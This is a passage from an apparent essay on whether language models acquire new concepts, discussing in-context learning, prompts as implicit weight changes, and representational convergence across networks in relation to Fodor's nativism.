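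Copying could still explain this apparent knowledge of the grid, because those neighbours may well have appeared together in the grid prompt that the activity came from, and by a late layer this activity may already include the copying circuit's prediction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also added the average difference between grid activity and ring activity to the activity on new ring prompts. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way to the grid, while random changes of the same size did almost nothing. The result suggests that the model has some general signal for which structure is in the prompt, although the added difference had much less effect on neighbours missing from the ring prompt.

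### Whether models can use what they pick up

A concept of a place on the grid should be useful for more than continuing the list. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this on four open models with 4 billion to 27 billion weights. They gave each model a list of words from a grid, then examples of an unstated rule, such as "answer with the word two places below", and then a new word to apply it to. Words two places apart never come next to each other in the list, so the model can't find the answer by copying.

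The models did badly, with the best results on the four-by-four grid at about 40%. Even that may overstate their grasp of the grid. The rule has only eight cases there, which together use each of the 16 words once, and the prompt gave six of those cases. A model that picked at random from the words not yet mentioned in the examples or the question would be right a third of the time.

Lepori and colleagues checked whether the rule itself was too hard. When they listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some of the models got more than 75% right. The models could therefore use a grid described to them much better than one they had to infer.

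A smaller change also caused errors. The models reliably named a possible next word when they continued the list directly, but often failed when the list was part of a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though the grid was just as clear in their activity. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because they are present but do little outside the situation that produced them.

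The accuracy of the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, collapsed when the words formed a grid instead of a line. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. Newer, stronger models may do better, especially if they write out the grid while reasoning. Solving the task that way would be a real ability, but it would mean describing the list in familiar terms, which is closer to combining old concepts than to forming a new primitive one.

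### Prompts as temporary weight changes

Several researchers have shown that a prompt can have the same effect as a change in the weights. This challenges the argument from frozen weights, which relies on the assumption that a model's resources stay the same if its weights do.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) found weights that make a simplified attention layer do exactly what one step of gradient descent would. Suppose a prompt pairs the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, then gives the input 3 without an output.

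- **Gradient descent.** A model that multiplies its input by w, with w starting at 0, has errors of −2 and −4. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient is the average of −2 × 1 and −4 × 2, which is −5. A step of size 0.2 raises w to 1, so the model's answer for 3 is 3.
- **Attention.** The layer compares the new input with each earlier one by multiplying them, which gives 3 and 6. It multiplies these by the outputs 2 and 4, giving 6 and 24, and takes the average, 15. Multiplied by 0.2, this also gives 3.

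The right answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there, and further layers can take more steps. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks of this kind on regression tasks, and the trained networks matched gradient descent almost perfectly. They expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in general.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the result from small networks doesn't carry over to real language models. The small networks had trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed would require over 99.99% of the entries in some of a language model's weight tables to be zero, and real models have far fewer zeros. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples also gives the same result in any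 order, but the order of examples in a prompt affects how well a model performs. Reordering four examples changed the accuracy of one of Xie and colleagues' networks by 10 to 40 percentage points.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a different result that applies to almost any transformer. Attention gathers information from the prompt and passes it to an ordinary layer of weights. Suppose it passes on 1 when the model processes a word alone and 1.5 when a prompt comes first, and the next weight is 2. With the prompt, the result is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Without the prompt, a weight of 3 would give the same result (3 × 1 = 3), so the prompt has the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3.

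For a whole layer with weights W, let a be the list of numbers that attention passes on without the prompt, and a′ the list with it. The smallest change in the weights that has the same effect is

change in W = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

In the example, this is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1 = 1. Researchers have used changes of the same simple form to edit single facts in a language model. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to later layers.

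The equivalent weight in this example depends on the word being processed. For another word, attention might pass on 1 when the word appears alone and 0.5 when it follows the same prompt, which would make the equivalent weight 1. No single new weight is right for both words, so the prompt does not act like one lasting update. Dherin and colleagues approximated the separate changes with a single one, but they tested this only on regression in a one-layer network. They also stress that the computer never calculates the changed weights.

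The most important limit is that the equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. Typing nonsense into an untrained network "updates its weights" in the same sense, so the equivalence can't by itself show that anything has been learned. Dherin and colleagues offer better evidence from a network trained to do regression. Its implicit weight changes reduced the error much as real training on the same examples did, and pointed in a similar direction.

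The result defeats one quick argument for nativism, that fixed weights mean fixed computation. With the same weights, the model may treat the next card differently after the prompt than it would have before. A nativist can answer that the weights determine in advance how the model will respond to every possible prompt. But the training program is just as fixed, and if it can serve as Turing's unchanging basic rules in a system that learns, so can the weights.

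### Training one new word

Engineers can also give a frozen model a new word that remains available after the prompt is gone, by adding the word to its vocabulary and training only that word's embedding. *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings* (2017) describes an early version that used as little as one sentence containing the word. The network became much better at predicting the new word, with little harm to its predictions of other words.

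*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes the method as a way for people and language models to share new concepts. Since everything else is frozen, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) applies the method to properties of a model's answers, such as their length. The training answers averaged 1,512 words for one new word and 90 for another, compared with the model's usual 778. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) explains that the training data can also include answers with roughly the opposite property, so that the new embedding makes the model more likely to produce one kind than the other.

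Training only the new word's embedding is ordinary gradient descent on a very small part of the network, and the examples determine what the word does. But the embedding can only get the frozen layers to do what they could already do, as the trained embeddings did in Zhong and Andreas's random transformers. A word for long answers looks like a new label for an old concept, since "write a long answer" would have the same effect. A word that got the model to do something no existing phrase could would be much more interesting, because it would give the model a symbol, not made up of other words, for something it couldn't put into words before.

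The model represents a word defined in the prompt using only what its frozen layers produce as they process the text, without a training procedure to search for a good embedding.

### Retrieval, combination or a temporary primitive

When a model picks up a word from a prompt, it could be retrieving an old concept, combining old concepts in a new way, or forming a new primitive concept that lasts as long as the prompt. Which of these happens may depend on the prompt. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary text and grid tasks straighten the path of a model's activity from word to word, but that question answering and learning from a few examples do not do so consistently. The paper suggests that models have several mechanisms and use whichever suits the task.

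Retrieval is the obvious explanation of how a model learns a word from "flurg means green". If it is right, "flurg" should activate the same feature as "green", and removing that feature should stop the model from using either word. Retrieval should also fail for concepts that the training text never required, as it did in Xie and colleagues' networks.

If the model instead combines old concepts, researchers should be able to change one part without affecting the rest. Suppose a prompt defines a "dax" as a striped cup without a handle. Replacing the model's feature for stripes with one for spots should make it apply "dax" to spotted cups without handles. Wu and colleagues' swaps of names and numbers worked this way. Raventós and colleagues' new tasks and the grids with listed coordinates also fit this account best.

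Neither retrieving nor combining old concepts would make the model's concepts innate, because the old ones came from training, when the weights could still change. A frozen model is therefore more like an adult who hears a new word than like a newborn, and Fodor's argument was about where the first concepts come from as well as the later ones.

A temporary primitive would be the most direct counterexample to Fodor, and the hardest to establish. Being temporary would not disqualify it, since someone who learns a term in a card game and forgets it the next morning still had the concept for an evening. But we would need evidence that the new word has its own representation, and that the model isn't just retrieving information from the examples each time. Researchers could give the model the examples and then block its access to them, leaving only its activity for the new word. A new primitive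 would be the best explanation if the model could still use the word in unfamiliar tasks and combine it with other words, even after the features for related old concepts were removed.

Places on Park and colleagues' grid are the closest thing so far to a candidate for a new concept, because nothing about apples or sand determines where the words "apple" and "sand" go. But the mixing that Arditi describes could produce much of the pattern in the model's activity, and the models that Lepori and colleagues tested could rarely use the pattern for anything else.

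## Why separately trained networks arrive at similar representations

Two networks that start from different random weights often end up with similar features. A nativist can take this as a sign that the endpoints were fixed in advance, much as in Fodor's attractor proposal, where experience of dogs leads everyone's brain to the same built-in attractor. An empiricist can reply that both networks found the same structure in the world. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how similar the networks are and whether the similarity changes when the training data change.

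### How to compare two networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that two concepts are similar if they have nearby positions in a network's space of activity. In 1992 Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore objected that another network may have a different number of units, and its units may respond to different things, so there would be no way to tell whether a position in one network means the same as a position in the other.

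Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared networks using distances between representations instead of individual units. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured how far apart each pair of inputs was in each network's hidden layer, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. This works even if the networks have different numbers of units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, does much the same thing. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two whole tables of similarities. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) showed that CKA can match up the layers of networks with different starting weights and widths, where earlier measures failed.

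Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used a less demanding measure that ignores distances and counts shared neighbours. For each item, it lists the k nearest items in each network:

score = average over all items of (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

The two kinds of measure can disagree completely. Suppose that two networks each place six items along a line:

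| | Dog | Wolf | Oak | Pine | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

With k = 1, the neighbour score is 1 because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. But network A puts the trees near the animals and network B puts the vehicles there, so the correlation between the distances is −0.11. With k = 2, the neighbour score falls to 0.5.

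High scores can also arise by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that measures such as CKA give wider networks higher scores even when the activity in both networks being compared is random noise. Depth causes a similar problem, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each require 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each require 1,600, so a high score by chance becomes more likely.

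To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29, and any score below the threshold becomes 0.

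### Similarity between networks of the same kind

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the light readings in several ways, comparing these codes to the senses of different species, and trained five networks on each code. Networks that used the same code but different starting weights had hidden-layer correlations above 0.87. Among three of the codes, correlations between networks trained on different codes were also above 0.8, although one of these codes correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two before training. However, every network had to sort the samples into the same five categories with only three hidden units, which left little room for the networks to differ.

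In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made the comparison with much larger networks. They trained four copies of an image network on the same photographs, changing only the starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the unit in another network whose activity correlated most closely with its own. In the first layer, some units had almost perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, but for others the best match was only about 0.3. Matches were worst in the fourth layer.

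Some of the unmatched units may represent shared information that the networks divide up differently. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six units to represent variation among faces and another that uses five. If each unit can have only one partner, one of the six will be unmatched even if the two groups carry the same information.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, whereas the representations of weaker models varied more. Language models' representations can be even more similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) gave six language models written descriptions of pictures and compared how each model arranged the descriptions within a category. The RSA correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even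 for models from different families.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) provides a more demanding test. Its method, vec2vec, translates the numbers that one model assigns to a text into the numbers that another model would assign to it. The translator never receives both models' numbers for the same text, so it has to match the two sets by their overall shape, like matching two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. In one test, it picked out the right text from about 8,000 candidates 99% of the time, while a standard method for matching two sets of points almost never did. Translation without paired examples would be impossible if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But the test texts came from the same collection as the translator's training texts, and both models had learned from human writing.

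### Pictures and words

Huh and colleagues think networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures, text or other data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we perceive are shadows of a more fundamental reality.

They support it with a mathematical argument about an idealized world, in which a network learns to tell pairs of events that occur close together from random pairs. The best solution makes the similarity of two events a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

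ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If each event makes up 10% of observations and the two form 5% of nearby pairs, their pointwise mutual information is ln(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If the events are unrelated, it is 0. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for words, so a network trained on either will arrive at the same similarities.

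Colours provide a real example. Huh and colleagues arranged colours in space according to which ones tend to occur near each other in photographs. The result resembled the arrangement based on human perception, and so did one based on how language models represent colour words.

Huh and colleagues also gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

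Later work suggests that much of the disagreement between vision and language models is real. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on equally large collections. For a picture of a car, a vision model might choose another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models remained stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories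 but not on which items within them are most similar.

One possible explanation is that captions leave out most of what a picture contains. Koepke and colleagues tested this by giving the language models descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions increased agreement at first, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, the overall agreement measured by RSA between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models.

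Gröger and colleagues found that the choice of measure also matters. Before calibration, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealized argument also predicts matching distances, so shared neighbours are evidence for only part of it.

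*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. Its method joins all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that two models share. In the example with six items, each network needs five links and the two share three, so the score is 0.6. In real vision and language models, this score also generally rose with ability after calibration. The trend weakened when the method required the lengths of the links to match too.

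It is less clear whether convergence will continue. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models did not keep getting closer to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests improved, though the trend partly continued when ability was measured with tests of commonsense and text prediction. The evidence supports a limited version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which pictures and words lead networks to similar broad groupings, but it does not support the stronger claim that they lead to the same representation.

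### Different features and different algorithms

The features that researchers find in a network can depend on chance, even when the data are identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity from the same language model, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features each were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features.

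This is evidence about the autoencoders, not about separately trained language models, since only one Llama model was involved. Suppose a model's activity varies within a plane. One autoencoder might describe it with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 45° and 135°. The two autoencoders share no features, but each pair of directions can describe every point in the plane.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappeared from one autoencoder to the next carried most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features contributed much less, and many responded to rare details of spelling or wording. Although they did not reappear individually, they tended to lie within regions of the activity that did. So a low count of shared features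 doesn't prove that two networks represent different things. But it makes it harder to say exactly which concepts a network has, which is a problem for any theory on which the concepts come from a definite innate list.

Other differences are in the networks themselves, such as whether they learn modular addition by the clock or the pizza method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues studied often use the pizza method, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it at once. Changing a network's width or attention strength can abruptly switch it from one method to the other.

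Two networks can compute XOR with different hidden units. In the network described earlier, one hidden unit computes OR and the other computes AND. Another network's hidden units could compute "first but not second" and "second but not first", and its output unit could add the results.

| Inputs | Hidden units: OR, AND | Hidden units: first only, second only |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
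| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both networks give the right output every time, but the OR and AND units have the same activations for the two middle rows, while the other pair of units has the same activations for the top and bottom rows. The distances between rows in one hidden layer have a correlation of −0.79 with those in the other. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) gives a similar example and asks why real networks trained on XOR resemble each other when such different solutions work. The task alone can't explain the resemblance, so something about the networks or their training must make some solutions more likely than others.

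### Whether similar representations share a content

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity of content can't replace sameness of content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but if "dead" meant anything similar to being dead, some living people would count as dead. Similarity also fails to carry over when concepts combine. A cat is similar to a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is similar to an explosion because both are dangerous, but cats have little in common with explosions. Things are always similar in some particular respect, so a claim of similarity needs to specify which one.

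A vision model and a language model can both group cars together, even if one represents cars as similar when they are photographed from the same angle and the other when they are the same make. If sharing a concept requires exactly the same pattern of similarities, these models don't share the concept CAR. But people probably don't either, since a mechanic and a child are likely to see different cars as alike.

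On Fodor's causal theory, a concept's content doesn't depend on its pattern of similarities, so the mechanic and the child can share CAR however differently they arrange cars in their minds. Matching patterns also don't guarantee shared content. Two networks could have identical distances between their representations even though one represents ten temperatures and the other ten levels of loudness, just as one network can compute XOR for lamps or for votes.

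*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Without an account of what fixes a representation's content, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared representation of reality. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which is close to Shea's approach. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align but denies that they are converging on reality. In Huh and colleagues' idealized world, reality is a probability distribution over events, not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge on a representation of that distribution. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet agreed on the endpoint of convergence.

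Convergence supports only limited inferences for either side. It is evidence about how networks come to organize their inputs in similar ways, which is the part of the nativist's case it was supposed to support. It doesn't establish that the networks share concepts in Fodor's sense.

### Separating the possible causes

Separately trained networks may develop similar representations because they share data, an objective, an architecture or a preference for simple functions. Many current models share all four to some extent, so it is hard to separate these causes by comparing finished models. Li and colleagues' four networks differed only in their starting weights. Their similarity is evidence that starting weights don't fully determine a network's representations, but it doesn't identify which of the shared factors was responsible.

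The best test of whether the training objective shapes representations is to train networks on the same pictures but give them different tasks. *What shapes feature representations?* describes experiments in which networks learned to report properties such as shape or texture. Networks trained on the same task had the most similar representations, even when shape and texture were so strongly correlated in the pictures that a network trained on one could have learned a good deal about the other.

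*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares 64 existing vision models on 23 collections of pictures to test whether models with relatively similar representations on one collection also have relatively similar representations on another. The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. But the models weren't trained for this study, and their objectives were tied to their training data. For example, only models trained on pictures with captions had used the largest datasets, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

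To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to vary it while keeping the data and objective the same. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) applies this design to 35 vision models with shared training data, to test which measures can be used to identify models of the same family. *What shapes feature representations?* found that architecture had some effect on similarity, but the task had a clearer one. It also found that untrained networks are somewhat similar to trained ones, so part of the similarity between trained networks exists before training. The switch between the clock and pizza algorithms is the clearest effect of architecture, because the task stays the same while the method changes.

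**Data.** In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi compared networks of the same type trained on different photographs, one to classify objects and the other to classify places. They joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other with a simple trained connection, a technique called stitching. The combined network still worked well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Stitching shows only that two networks are compatible, since the connection can correct for some differences between them. The photographs, though different, also came from the same world, where edges and textures are everywhere.

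Training data differed more among Huh and colleagues' 78 models, 49 of which had the same architecture and objective but learned from different sets of images, many of them artificial. In the published comparison, models are grouped by ability, and these 49 aren't analysed separately. But weaker models varied more in their representations, and artificial images may well produce weaker models, so some of that variation probably came from the data.

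**Simplicity.** Huh and colleagues suggest that larger networks converge partly because they have a stronger preference for simple functions. They cite earlier research on this preference but don't vary it on its own. Mingard and colleagues varied it by changing the spread of the starting weights, but they measured how well the networks generalized, not how similar their hidden layers were. A direct test would train networks with strong and weak preferences on the same data and compare their representations.

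Huh and colleagues also propose that the more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Many representations work for telling cats from dogs, but far fewer also work for judging distances and recognizing faces. If so, the requirements of the tasks are one cause of convergence, distinct from both built-in concepts and simple copying of the data.

### What convergence means for nativism

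Networks trained on the same data should become similar whether they acquire concepts by triggering or by learning, so the important test is to change the data. A trigger need not resemble what the concept is about, so changing someone's experience could prevent a concept from becoming available but could not give it different content. If people acquired DOG by triggering, those who had met only poodles and those who had met only huskies could end up with the same concept.

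When two networks receive the same pictures but one must report shape and the other texture, they form different representations. Exposure to shapes and textures therefore doesn't by itself determine what a network learns to represent. A nativist who replied that each task triggers a different innate feature would have to posit an innate feature for every grouping a network could learn to use, because labels can pick out any group of pictures, including the random assortments in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

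Similarity that survives a change of training data is better evidence for built-in structure. Possible examples are the similar early layers of networks trained on objects and on places, and the resemblance between trained and untrained networks. But photographs of objects and photographs of places may share the structure that makes the early layers similar, such as edges in every direction. A stricter test would train networks on images in which edges run in only one direction. If the networks still developed detectors for edges in every direction, their design would be the likely explanation.

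People choose the training labels and write the captions and text, so a nativist could argue that networks end up with similar categories because they all copy them from people, whose own concepts are innate. The colour experiment is some evidence against this, since the arrangement based on photographs used no colour words. But it concerns only colour, and Huh and colleagues admit that researchers may also steer AI towards human-like representations by choosing which designs to pursue.

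Built-in biases and data can also work together, as they do in the indigo bunting. Experiments with birds raised in a planetarium show that buntings share a mechanism for finding north but get its location from the sky. Wild buntings all settle on the same point in the sky, so an observer who had watched only wild birds might conclude that the location was innate.
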